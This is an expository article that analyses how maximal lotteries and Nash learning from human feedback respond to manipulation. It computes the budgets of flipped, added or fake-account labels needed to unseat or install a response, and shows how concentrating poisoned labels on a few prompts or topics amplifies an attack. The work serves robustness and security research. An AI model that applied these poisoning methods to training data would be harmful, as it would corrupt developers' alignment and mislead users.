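# Coalitional manipulation and data poisoning of maximal lotteries and Nash learning from human feedback

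## How pairwise comparisons become a policy

Developers train language models to match people's judgments of the models' answers. These judgments are usually comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. Training turns many comparisons into a policy, which assigns a probability to every response the model could give to a prompt. Annotators disagree, and the training procedure determines how much each one's opinion counts, so in that respect it is a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha et al., 2026) surveys recent work that studies this procedure using social choice theory, the mathematics of combining individual preferences into a collective decision.

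Nash learning from human feedback is one of these training procedures. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* as an alternative to the standard method, which scores each response and then trains for high scores. Nash learning uses no scores and aims for a policy that no other policy beats when annotators compare the responses of the two. In its simplest form, that policy is the outcome of the maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s. Because each label is a vote, poisoning the training data is largely the same problem as manipulating the voting rule. The number of false labels an attacker needs depends on how the rule calculates its outcome. An example with one prompt and three responses is enough to show this calculation.

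### Shares, margins and cycles

Call the responses a, b and c. The preference function P(a over b) is the share of annotators who prefer a to b. If nobody is undecided, P(a over b) and P(b over a) add up to 1. The margin is the difference between the two:

m(a,b) = P(a over b) − P(b over a)

The margin m(a,b) runs from −1, when everyone prefers b, to 1, when everyone prefers a. Swapping the responses flips the sign, so m(b,a) = −m(a,b), and the margin of a response against itself is 0.

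Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, give an example with 900 voters in three groups of 300. With letters in place of their numbers, the first group ranks a over b over c, the second a over c over b, and the third b over c over a. Two groups out of three put a above b, so P(a over b) is 2/3 and m(a,b) is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The other two pairs come out the same way:

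| Margin of row over column | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| b | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| c | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

Real data sets rarely contain whole rankings. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead compute each pair's margin from raw counts, subtracting losses from wins and dividing by the number of times anyone compared the pair. A pair that nobody compared gets a margin of 0. Either way, the rule uses only the table of margins. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that two populations with quite different opinions can produce the same table. The rule then gives both populations the same policy.

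In the table above, response a beats both of the others by a majority. A response that beats every other response in this way is a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French theorist who argued that such an option ought to win. There may not be one. Suppose that out of 100 annotators

- 40 rank a over b over c,
- 35 rank b over c over a,
- 25 rank c over a over b.

Then 65 prefer a to b, 75 prefer b to c, and 60 prefer c to a. This is a majority cycle, even though each annotator's own preferences are consistent. The margins are m(a,b) = 0.30, m(b,c) = 0.50 and m(c,a) = 0.20.

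### The maximal lottery

Whichever single response a voting rule picks from a cycle, a majority prefers another one. A maximal lottery avoids this problem by being a probability distribution over the responses. It is defined by a game in which two players each choose a distribution and draw one response from it. The first player's payoff is the margin of her response over her opponent's, and the second player's payoff is the negative of that margin, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, since both players have the same options. A maximal lottery is an optimal mixed strategy in this game, meaning a distribution with the best guaranteed expected payoff.

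Von Neumann's minimax theorem ensures that such a strategy exists. The value of the game is always 0, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes, because the margin table is antisymmetric, so neither player has an advantage. A distribution p is therefore a maximal lottery if its expected margin against every other distribution is at least zero.

There are infinitely many other distributions, but checking the single responses is enough. The expected margin of p against a mixture of responses is just an average of its expected margins against the responses in the mixture. If none of those is negative, the average cannot be negative either. And a single response is itself a distribution, with probability 1 on one item, so a maximal lottery has to pass against it anyway. This gives a test, which Brandl and Brandt take as their definition: p is maximal if and only if, for every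 single response y,

p(a)·m(a,y) + p(b)·m(b,y) + p(c)·m(c,y) ≥ 0

with more terms if there are more responses.

For the 900 voters, the distribution that puts all probability on a has an expected margin of 0 against a, 1/3 against b and 1/3 against c, so it passes. It is the only distribution that does, because any distribution that puts some probability on b or c has an expected margin of −(p(b) + p(c))/3 against a, which is negative. The same reasoning works for any number of responses and any size of majority, so a Condorcet winner gets probability 1 even if it beats its closest rival by 51 to 49.

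Now the cycle. Write x for m(a,b), y for m(b,c) and z for m(c,a), all three positive. The test produces three conditions:

- against a: z·p(c) − x·p(b) ≥ 0
- against b: x·p(a) − y·p(c) ≥ 0
- against c: y·p(b) − z·p(a) ≥ 0

Multiply the first by y, the second by z and the third by x, and add them up. Everything cancels and the sum is 0. Three quantities that are each at least zero can only add up to zero if all of them are zero, so the three conditions hold as equalities. Solving them gives p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = y : z : x, or, written out,

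p(a) = m(b,c)/S, p(b) = m(c,a)/S, p(c) = m(a,b)/S, where S = m(a,b) + m(b,c) + m(c,a).

Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For the 100 annotators, S happens to be 1, so a gets 0.50, b gets 0.20 and c gets 0.30 (own calculation). Munos and colleagues state an equilibrium, without showing the steps, for a cycle among three types of people in which two types are slightly more common than the third, and the formula reproduces it exactly.

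Response a has the highest probability because b beats c by a large margin, even though a takes no part in that comparison. If b's lead over c grows, a's probability rises.

The solution is nearly always unique. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, note that an odd number of voters with strict preferences guarantees it. Exact ties are the exception. If voters split 50–50 between two responses, for example, every distribution passes the test. For longer lists of responses, a computer finds the lottery by linear programming. The three-response case is still more realistic than it looks, because Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 alternatives in which the lottery put positive probability on fewer than four of them on average.

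### From a voting rule to a training method

Germain Kreweras first considered maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn proposed them independently in 1984 and worked out their properties. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered the idea several times, and it is also called the "game theory method" and the "von Neumann winner". Kreweras used only the signs of the margins, while Fishburn also allowed other transformations or the untransformed margins, and this choice matters for manipulation. If only the signs are used, every three-way cycle gives each response exactly 1/3, and a false report has no effect unless it reverses a majority (own calculation). Nash learning uses the full margins, so every report in a cycle moves the probabilities a little.

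Part of the appeal of maximal lotteries is that, as Brandl and colleagues proved, they are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies two kinds of consistency. First, if two separate electorates agree on a lottery, the combined electorate should choose it too. Second, adding variants of an existing alternative should not change the probabilities of unrelated alternatives, and the variants should divide their share as they would in a contest among themselves.

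Munos and colleagues arrived at the same object from machine learning. Their method has two stages. First they train a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and outputs an estimate of P(a over b). The model can start out as a language model with instructions to compare two answers, and human comparisons then refine it. In the second stage they look for the policy whose worst-case win rate is highest:

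maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

where P(π over π′) is the probability that a random annotator prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. This is again a game between two players, and its equilibrium is the Nash policy.

The game uses win rates as payoffs and the maximal lottery uses margins, but the solutions are the same. A margin is twice a preference share minus 1, so a policy with the best guaranteed win rate also has the best guaranteed margin. An expected margin of at least zero means a win rate of at least one half. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove the equivalence in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, and show that it still holds when some annotators are indifferent, as long as those annotators choose at random. Halpern and colleagues state the conditions for it, which are a fixed prompt, a finite set of candidate responses and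 no regularisation. In practice, developers add a penalty (the KL term) that keeps the policy close to the model they started from, so a deployed Nash policy is a regularised version of a maximal lottery.

A language model has too many possible responses to list in a margin table, so training approaches the equilibrium by self-play. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' variant, the current policy generates several responses to a prompt, each response's reward is its average preference share against the others, and reinforcement learning shifts probability towards responses with higher rewards. Munos and colleagues draw the opposing response from a blend of the current policy and the initial one. Later algorithms, such as the one in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), are designed to reach the same kind of equilibrium with more stable updates.

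There is some evidence that training a real network produces the policy the theory predicts. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name its favourite colour, and trained it on 2,048 synthetic comparisons among red, green and blue. When three out of five simulated people ranked blue first, the self-play policy converged to blue with probability close to one. When the simulated population formed a cycle with equal margins, the policy chose each colour about a third of the time. This was an easy test, with one prompt, three one-word answers, no KL penalty, and preference shares taken directly from the data set instead of a learned preference model. It confirms that self-play can find a maximal lottery when the margins are known, but it did not test the harder case of open-ended text and estimated margins.

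The standard method, the reward-model pipeline, treats the same comparisons differently. It assumes that each response has a single score r and that the scores determine the preference shares through the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Equal scores mean an even split, and the larger the gap, the closer the higher-scored response's share comes to 1. Developers fit a reward model by choosing the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. Then they train the policy by reinforcement learning to produce responses with high scores, usually with the same kind of KL penalty. Because scores are numbers, they cannot represent a cycle such as r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). On the cyclic colours, the reward-trained policy of Maura-Rivero and colleagues converged to green with probability one, an arbitrary choice. With blue as the majority favourite,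 it converged to red. Under ideal conditions, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda scores, the sum of their preference shares against all the others, and a majority favourite can have a lower Borda score than another response.

### What a false report can do

Munos and colleagues suggest that a Nash policy is less sensitive than the reward-model solution. In their example with three types of people, a slight change in the mix moves the equilibrium only slightly but makes the reward-trained policy jump from one response to another. Kim and colleagues are more pessimistic, because both methods jump in their example of two nearly tied responses. If 501 of 1,000 annotators prefer a to b, for instance, the Nash policy always gives a, but if two of those 501 switch their labels, it always gives b (own calculation).

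Both examples are correct. The example from Munos and colleagues is well inside a cycle, where the formula above varies smoothly, while the one from Kim and colleagues is at a majority threshold, where the policy changes abruptly. A claim that Nash learning is robust or fragile therefore means little without some account of how far the population is from such a threshold.

Even inside a cycle, an annotator can sometimes gain by misreporting. In the example with 100 annotators, suppose one of the 35 who rank b over c over a reports c over b over a instead. This single false label lowers the margin m(b,c) from 0.50 to 0.48 and leaves the other two margins unchanged. The formula now gives a probability of about 0.490 to a, 0.204 to b and 0.306 to c (own calculation). The annotator's least favourite response, a, has become slightly less likely, and their favourite, b, slightly more likely, even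 though one more person now ranks b below c.

No repair will remove this possibility altogether. Brandl and colleagues cite Allan Gibbard's 1977 result that if a rule never gives probability to a response that everyone ranks below some other response, and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, then the rule must be random dictatorship, which picks one voter at random and follows that voter's first choice. Maximal lotteries meet the first requirement and are not random dictatorship, so some voters can sometimes gain by lying. Gibbard's theorem does not establish how many voters that takes in a given population, how much they gain, or whether an outsider with a batch of fake accounts could do better. Because a Nash policy is computed from annotators' reports, without access to what they really think, the remaining question is who can change the policy by reporting falsely and what resources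 they would need.

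## Kinds of attack and how their size is counted

Annotators can lie on their own initiative, outsiders can pay them to lie, and someone with access to the data can change labels without involving an annotator. Computational social choice, the field that studies voting rules as algorithms, has separate names for many of these cases because the attackers have different powers and motives. Research on the security of machine learning adds the term data poisoning. A figure such as "30 annotators" or "1 percent of the labels" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attacker it refers to.

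### Manipulation, bribery, control and poisoning

In coalitional manipulation, voters misreport their preferences to get a result they like better. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (Menton and Singh, 2018) gives an example under the Borda rule. A voter prefers Ted to Mike and Mike to Jeff, but Mike is Ted's strongest opponent, so the voter reports Ted over Jeff over Mike. Ranking a strong rival lower than one really does is called burying. An annotator buries a response by marking it as worse than a bad one because it competes with the annotator's favourite.

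In *The Impact of a Coalition*, Xia (2023) defines a coalition of at most B voters as successful if its members can change their votes so that every one of them prefers the new winner to the old one. Xia also defines the margin of victory as the size of the smallest group that could change the winner by voting differently, whether or not its members prefer the new winner. Every successful manipulation changes the winner, so the margin of victory is never larger than the smallest manipulating coalition. There can be a margin of victory even when no coalition can manipulate the result. In the earlier example of 501 annotators against 499, any two of the 501 could reverse the result but don't want to, and the 499 can't change it by voting differently.

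A bribe can give voters a reason to change their ballots when they otherwise have none. In *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Constructive Control*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009) define bribery as the problem of deciding whether an outsider can make a given candidate win by rewriting the ballots of at most k voters, where k is the budget. The outsider has an advantage over a coalition because he can pick the voters, while a coalition's members often already vote the right way and so cannot move a margin any further. In learning from human feedback, the direct counterpart is paying crowd workers for particular labels. Faliszewski and colleagues add that the calculation need not involve cheating, since a voter's price can also stand for how hard that voter is to persuade.

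In control, someone with power over the election, whom the literature calls the chair, adds, removes or divides up voters or candidates without altering the ballots themselves. Everyday examples are get-out-the-vote drives, awkward polling dates and gerrymandering. For preference data, the chair is whoever recruits the annotators, discards some of their work as low quality, or chooses the responses they compare. Adding fake accounts is also control. In Faliszewski and colleagues' model, the chair can add voters only from a given pool, with the preferences they already have, whereas Xia's version lets the chair add any votes. Xia's version fits fake accounts better because their owner decides what they report. Adding candidate responses is control too, but it changes the list of options rather than the opinions about them.

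A Roman murder trial of about 105 CE, retold by Menton and Singh, had elements of both control and manipulation. The senate was split between acquittal, banishment and death, and Pliny the Younger led the acquittal bloc, which was slightly the largest. Under the usual procedure, the senators would have voted first on guilt and then on punishment, and banishment would probably have won. Pliny persuaded them to hold a single vote among all three options, which was much like control. The senators who wanted death feared an acquittal, so they voted for banishment instead, a manipulation that defeated Pliny's plan.

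Data poisoning does not require voters. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes two common forms for preference data. A label flip reverses a comparison that is already in the data, so it corresponds to a replacement attack and leaves the size of the data set unchanged. Data injection appends new comparisons, which corresponds to an addition attack.

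### What the attacker wants

Faliszewski and colleagues separate constructive attacks, which try to make a favourite win, from destructive ones, which try to stop somebody from winning. For a rule that picks a single winner, that covers most of what an attacker could want. Under a lottery, a response can have any probability between 0 and 1, so an attacker might try to

- unseat the current winner, so that it no longer has probability 1,
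- put a target response at probability 1,
- raise the target's probability by some smaller amount,
- raise the coalition's expected utility, the average value its members place on what the policy produces.

An attack can achieve some of these and fail at others. Suppose that out of 100 annotators

- 30 rank a over b over c,
- 30 rank b over a over c,
- 40 rank c over b over a.

If everyone is honest, b beats a by 70 to 30 and c by 60 to 40, so b is the Condorcet winner. Now the 30 annotators who like a best bury b by reporting a over c over b. Response c then beats b by 70 to 30, while b still beats a by 70 to 30 and a still beats c by 60 to 40. This is a majority cycle with margins m(c,b) = 0.4, m(b,a) = 0.4 and m(a,c) = 0.2. In a three-way cycle each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives the following lottery (own calculation):

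| Response | Probability, honest reports | Probability after burying |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.40 |
| b | 1 | 0.20 |
| c | 0 | 0.40 |

The coalition's lie has raised the probability of its favourite, a, from 0 to 0.40. It has also cut the probability of its second choice, b, from 1 to 0.20 and raised that of its least favourite, c, from 0 to 0.40. Whether the members are better off depends on how much they like b. If they value a at 1, c at 0 and b at some number v in between, their expected utility is v when they report honestly and 0.40 + 0.20v when they lie. Lying therefore benefits them only if v is below 0.5. If v is 0.8, lying lowers their expected utility from 0.8 to 0.56.

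Whether this counts as a successful attack therefore depends on the goal chosen. Kim and colleagues measure a group's power by the probability it can obtain for its favourite, and by that measure the burying worked. They say the measure shows how far a group can become over-represented, not whether its members have an incentive to lie.

The coalition's lie was also risky because its effect depended on the other voters' opinions. If the middle group had ranked b over c over a, response b would still have won under honest reports by the same 70 to 30 and 60 to 40, but the same lie would have made c beat both of the others and given it probability 1 (own calculation). *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (2012) studies coalitions that face this risk. They have only probabilistic beliefs about the other votes and choose their reports to maximise the chance that their target wins.

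Poisoning research often assumes that the attacker has more information. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) assumes full knowledge of the environment, which NIST would call a white-box attack. This assumption is strong but sensible for finding the worst case, because an attacker who has to guess will usually need a larger budget than one who can calculate the exact minimum.

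Nika and colleagues also use a broader kind of target, a whole policy. The attack succeeds if the trained policy comes within a chosen distance of that target, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. By this measure, the burying coalition moved the policy by 0.40 + 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.60, and the maximum for any attack on a single prompt is 2 (own calculation).

### Annotators or comparisons

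The burying coalition made up 30 percent of the annotators. If the developer stores each ranking as three pairwise labels, the data set has 300 labels, and the coalition changed 30 of them, one per member. The same attack therefore counts as 30 percent if measured by annotators and 10 percent if measured by labels. Someone with access to the file could have produced the same policy without recruiting anyone, by reversing any 30 of the 60 labels that favoured b over c (own calculation).

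The number of comparisons one dishonest annotator can poison depends on how annotators work. A full ranking of n responses contains n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so a dishonest annotator can falsify up to 3 labels by ranking three responses and up to 45 by ranking ten.

Unlike a set of single labels, a ranking has to be consistent. In a three-way cycle, a ranking can therefore agree with at most two of the three majorities, while three separate labels can strengthen all three (own calculation). Faliszewski and colleagues allow for this freedom in what they call microbribery, where each voter has a table of pairwise preferences that may contain cycles, and the briber pays separately for each changed entry. The attack in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) has much the same structure, since it seeks the cheapest set of flipped labels that steers a reward model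 to the attacker's target.

The unit also affects how hard it is to plan an attack. In Copeland voting, a candidate scores a point for every majority win. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that deciding whether a bribe of k whole ballots can succeed is NP-hard under this rule, so no known method is fast in every case. But they find fast methods for microbribery when the goal is to stop a candidate from winning. Smaller units do not always make planning easier. *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* (2009) shows that for some rules, the problem is NP-hard for an attacker who controls some individual preferences, even though it is easy for one who controls whole voters. These are worst-case results for other voting rules, and with three responses an attacker could try every option.

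An annotator who sees the same pair many times can also mix true and false labels in any proportion. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that labelers can manipulate existing methods of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which usually means the reward-model pipeline). *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) connects this to the freedom to vary the proportions. In its limiting case, where labelers can choose only the direction of each answer, RLHF approaches a rule that nobody can gain by manipulating. This restriction would not be enough to protect a Nash policy, because the 30 annotators above changed only the direction of one answer each, and those who valued b below 0.5 gained from it.

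### Replacing, adding and deleting labels

Take a pair with 100 labels, 60 for a and 40 for b, so that m(a,b) = 0.20. Five false labels have different effects depending on how they get there:

- If the attacker reverses five labels, the count becomes 55 to 45 and the margin 0.10.
- If the attacker adds five labels for b, the count becomes 60 to 45 and the margin about 0.14.

Replacing a label moves a vote from one side to the other, so it changes the difference between the two counts by two. Adding a label changes the difference by one and increases the total. Deleting labels is a form of control, and deleting five of the 60 labels for a leaves 55 to 40, a margin of about 0.16 (own calculations).

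Addition budgets are also easy to misread because the denominator can be either the original data or the combined data. An attacker who adds 100 labels to 100 honest ones has added 100 percent of the original data but controls 50 percent of the combined data. The two figures are almost the same at 1 percent but far apart at high rates.

Replacement is the stronger attack in these examples, but it works only on comparisons that already exist. Yang and colleagues stress this limit and show that deciding whether some set of flips will bring the trained policy close enough to a target is NP-hard in general. Nika and colleagues study an attacker who adds data and has far more freedom. They assume that, for a given prompt and response, the attacker can find a second response that differs from the first in whatever way the attack requires.

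This freedom can matter a lot for a maximal lottery computed from raw counts. A pair that nobody has compared gets a margin of 0, and an attacker can't change that by flipping labels because the pair has none. Adding one label changes the margin to 1 or −1, the same size as the margin from a unanimous vote of a thousand annotators (own calculation). A developer could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of comparisons per pair. A learned preference model would probably also reduce the effect, since it estimates each pair partly from similar ones.

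### Where the false labels are

The number of false labels also doesn't show which labels are false, and the same number can change a maximal lottery or leave it unchanged. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes adversarial flips from random noise, such as annotation errors. In the burying example, 30 false labels out of 300 reduced b's probability from 1 to 0.20. If instead 10 percent of the labels on each side of each pair are wrong by accident, there are also 30 false labels, but b keeps probability 1. Its lead over a falls from 70–30 to 66–34, and its lead over c from 60–40 to 58–42. If every label has the same chance ε of being reversed, and ε is below one half, each margin is multiplied on average by 1 − 2ε. Multiplying all margins by the same positive number does not change the maximal lottery (own calculation).

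Even deliberate attacks can flip more labels than necessary. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* includes a method that takes a poisoned data set and searches for one with fewer flips that produces the same reward function. The number of false labels in a successful attack is therefore an upper limit on the number needed.

Concentrating false labels on particular prompts makes a still larger difference. Suppose a data set has 100,000 labels spread evenly over 1,000 prompts, with one pair of responses and 100 labels per prompt. An attacker replaces 1,000 labels, or 1 percent. If these are spread evenly too, each prompt gets one false label, and a 60–40 majority becomes 59–41. If the attacker puts them all on 20 prompts, half of the labels on those prompts are false, which turns a unanimous preference into a tie and reverses any smaller majority. These percentages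 don't depend on the number of prompts, because 2 percent of the prompts always hold 2,000 labels. Adding labels has a weaker effect than replacing them, since 1,000 false labels added to 2,000 original ones make up a third of the total, but it still turns 60–40 into 60–90 (own calculations).

An exact maximal lottery for a prompt depends only on the margins for that prompt, so an attack's size should be measured as a share of that prompt's labels. A low overall error rate does little to rule out an attack on a few questions, such as those about one company or one election.

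Annotators would find it harder to concentrate their labels like this than someone who edits the file. If nobody may label the same prompt twice, 50 false labels on a prompt require 50 accounts, though the same 50 can cover all 20 prompts. If prompts are also assigned at random and the 50 belong to a workforce of 1,000, only about five of them would label any given prompt (own calculation). Someone who edits the stored comparisons can bypass both the limit on repeat labels and the random assignment.

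In practice, a preference model learns from all prompts together, so labels on one prompt can affect its predictions on others. Honest labels on similar prompts may partly correct the false ones, or the false labels may affect prompts that nobody attacked. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this by reversing some or all of the labels on comparisons about one topic, so that the reward model learns the wrong preferences for that topic. A preference model trained on the same labels could learn the same mistakes, in which case the share of false labels on that topic would be the most informative measure of the attack's size.

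## How many false labels unseat a majority winner

The simplest target on a single prompt is a Condorcet winner, which keeps probability 1 until it loses a comparison. The number of false labels needed to make it lose one depends on its smallest lead.

### One pair of responses

Call the Condorcet winner w and its closest rival r. Suppose n honest labels compare the two and w leads by a margin d, so w has n·d more labels than r. A flip reduces this lead by two, while an added or deleted label reduces it by one. To put r ahead, an attacker therefore has to

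- flip more than n·d/2 labels, which is a share d/2 of the labels on that pair, or
- add or delete more than n·d labels.

With 1,000 labels split 520 to 480, d is 0.04 and the lead is 40 labels (own calculations):

| Attack | Labels for w | Labels for r | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 520 | 480 | w |
| 20 flips | 500 | 500 | tie |
| 21 flips | 499 | 501 | r |
| 40 additions | 520 | 520 | tie |
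| 41 additions | 520 | 521 | r |
| 41 deletions | 479 | 480 | r |

The 21 flipped labels are 2.1 percent of the labels on the pair. The 41 added labels equal 4.1 percent of the original number, or 3.9 percent of the enlarged set.

At an exact tie between w and r, choosing w with certainty is still a maximal lottery, but so are mixtures that give r some probability, and the training algorithm determines which of them results. With one more false label, r beats w, and choosing w with certainty is no longer a maximal lottery. If r also beats all the other responses, it gets all the probability, but if it loses to one of them, the result is a majority cycle in which w may keep some probability.

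Below the threshold, the lottery does not change. After 19 flips, w leads by only 501 to 499 but still has probability 1. Labels that compare two losing responses have no effect either, so an attacker could reverse every label between r and a third response and w would still have probability 1.

With a KL penalty, every flip changes the result. Suppose there are two responses and the starting model gives each probability 0.5. In the game with win rates as payoffs, the regularised equilibrium gives w probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/2τ)), where τ is the weight of the penalty. If τ is 0.01, w has probability 0.88 at 520 to 480, 0.73 after ten flips and 0.475 after 21 (own calculation). Each flip helps the attacker, but the 21st no longer causes a sudden drop in w's probability.

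Sampling error alone could also reverse a lead of 520 to 480. If 52 percent of all potential annotators prefer w, a fresh random sample of 1,000 labels would put r ahead about one time in ten. At 600 to 400, the attacker needs 101 flips or 201 additions, and sampling error would almost never reverse the result (own calculations). So when a small number of false labels can unseat the winner, the honest labels were already weak evidence that a majority of annotators prefer it.

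The d/2 rule needs one correction when some pairs have more labels than others. Suppose w leads r by 520 to 480 and leads a third response, s, by 12 to 8. The margin over s is 0.20, five times the margin over r, but three flips reverse it (own calculation). The smallest lead in labels, n·d, determines how few flips can unseat w, and that lead may be over a response that few annotators have compared with w.

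### Making a chosen response certain

An attacker who wants a particular response t to have probability 1 usually has more to do. If some response beats t, the lottery that always picks t has a negative expected margin against that response and fails the test. So t can have probability 1 only if no response beats it, and to rule out other lotteries, t must beat every other response outright. The attacker must therefore overturn all of t's defeats, including the worst.

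Each false ranking with t in first place adds a vote for t on all of its pairs at once, so an attacker who adds whole rankings only has to overcome t's worst defeat. If n honest annotators have ranked the responses and t's worst defeat is by a margin D, more than n·D false rankings are enough.

Replacing rankings takes more than n·D/2 of them, but that may not be enough. Suppose 99 annotators rank four responses:

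- 33 rank x over y over t over z,
- 33 rank y over z over t over x,
- 33 rank z over x over t over y.

Response t loses to each of the others by 66 to 33, so D is 1/3. Overturning any one defeat takes 17 changed votes, and overturning all three takes 51. But each annotator ranks only two responses above t, so converting one annotator can help t on only two pairs. Seventeen converts would supply at most 34 of the 51 changed votes, so the attacker needs 26 converts. The cost therefore depends on what kind of access the attacker has (own calculations):

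| Access | Smallest attack that makes t certain |
|---|---|
| Replace whole rankings | 26 rankings |
| Add whole rankings | 34 rankings |
| Flip single labels | 51 labels |
| Add single labels | 102 labels |

With single labels, the attacker has to overcome each defeat separately, so the false labels needed for each one add up. Promoting a response with one large defeat can therefore take fewer false labels than promoting a response with many narrow defeats.

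A coalition with more than half of the annotators can always dictate the result. If 501 out of 1,000 annotators put t first, t beats every other response by at least 501 to 499, even if the other 499 all put it last. No smaller share guarantees this, because if at least half of the annotators honestly put w first, no response can beat w, whatever the rest report. An outsider using fake accounts needs more of them than there are honest accounts to have the same guarantee, but needs far fewer if they know that the honest labels are split 520 to 480.

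These guarantees assume that every annotator labels every pair. If each annotator sees only some pairs, the coalition needs a majority of the labels on each pair that includes t, which it may not have even if it contains a majority of the annotators.

### The margin of victory in tournaments

Social choice theorists have studied similar thresholds for other voting rules. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2019) studies tournaments, which record which response wins each pairwise comparison, but not by how much. A tournament solution is a rule that picks a set of winners from this record. For a response in the winning set, the margin of victory is the smallest number of comparisons that must be reversed to remove it. For a response outside the set, it is minus the smallest number that must be reversed to add it.

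In the weighted version, each comparison has a weight, and the margin of victory is the smallest total weight of reversed comparisons that achieves the change. The weight could be the bribe needed to sway voters or referees. For preference data, it could be the number of labels that must be flipped to reverse a majority, which is 21 for a 520–480 split and 101 for 600–400.

Brill and colleagues cover the Copeland rule, which picks the responses with the most majority wins, and several rules based on chains of wins. The top cycle contains every response that can reach all the others through a chain of majority wins of any length, and the uncovered set requires chains of at most two wins. For the Banks set, a response has to come first in a group without cycles, and no response outside the group may beat every member of it. With ten responses, their general bounds come to the following:

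| Rule | Reversals that always suffice to remove a winner | Reversals that always suffice to bring in a loser |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 5 | 8 |
| Top cycle | 5 | 1 |
| Uncovered set | 5 | 4 |
| Banks set | 5 | 4 |

All the rules have the same bound for removing a winner because one attack works on all of them. The attacker sets the winner aside and picks the response with the most wins among the rest, which already beats about half of them. Reversing its defeats makes it a Condorcet winner, which each of these rules selects as the only winner. The large differences in the last column show how much easier it is to join a winning set than to win outright.

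*Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions* (Döring and Peters, 2024) extends the idea to data in which every pair has the same number of comparisons and an attacker can change any number of them. This setting is closer to preference data because it distinguishes a 60–40 majority from a 90–10 one. The paper studies Borda's rule, a weighted uncovered set and Split Cycle, which discards the smallest majority in each cycle and elects whatever is then undefeated. The number of changes needed to remove a winner can vary several-fold between rules on the same data. In one example with four alternatives and ten comparisons per pair, the same alternative is among the winners under all three rules, but removing it takes two changed comparisons under Split Cycle, three under Borda and seven under the weighted uncovered set.

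None of this work covers maximal lotteries. The tournament solution closest to them is the bipartisan set, which contains the responses with positive probability in a maximal lottery that counts every majority win as 1 and every defeat as −1. Brill and colleagues suggest it for future research. Their follow-up, *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2020), mentions the bipartisan set only as background, and Döring and Peters do not include it among their three rules.

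One of the bounds still holds for maximal lotteries, because they also give a Condorcet winner probability 1. With ten responses, an attacker can therefore always reduce a chosen response's probability to 0 by reversing at most five majorities (own deduction). In other respects, the bipartisan set is an imperfect guide to a Nash policy, since Nash learning uses the full margins. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats a, and both b and c beat d, all by a margin of 0.1, while d beats a by 0.3. The bipartisan set is a, b and c, with a third of the probability each. With the full margins, those probabilities give an expected margin of −0.03 against d, so a Nash policy must also give d positive probability (own calculation).

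### How hard the cheapest attack is to find

An attacker also has to work out which labels to falsify. It is easy to check whether a given coalition can make a target response t certain to be selected, because only the pairs that include t matter. Every member ranks t first and orders the other responses arbitrarily. The attack works if t then beats every other response; otherwise, no set of reports from that coalition would work. Attacks that add rankings or flip single labels are just as easy to work out, since the attacker only has to look up t's defeats.

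The exception is an attacker who can choose which rankings to replace. In the example with 99 annotators, each replaced ranking helped t against only two of its three rivals, so the attacker had to find a combination of replacements that reversed all of t's defeats. *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2010) analyses a voting rule that elects the candidate who needs the fewest such replacements to become a Condorcet winner, and proves that determining the rule's winner is NP-hard.

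Partial gains are harder to plan because the whole of each false ranking matters, including the order of the responses the coalition doesn't care about. Even putting the favourite first can be a mistake. In the earlier cycle of 100 annotators, suppose some of the 40 who rank a over b over c demote their own favourite and report b over a over c (own calculations):

| Annotators who switch | m(a,b) | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c |
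|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 14 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 16 | −0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The probability of c is proportional to a's lead over b. If a's supporters rank a second, behind b, they reduce that lead and shift probability from c, their least favourite, to both a and b. But if 16 of them do so, b beats both of the others and a's probability falls to zero. A coalition therefore has to know the other annotators' reports quite precisely to gain the most from this strategy.

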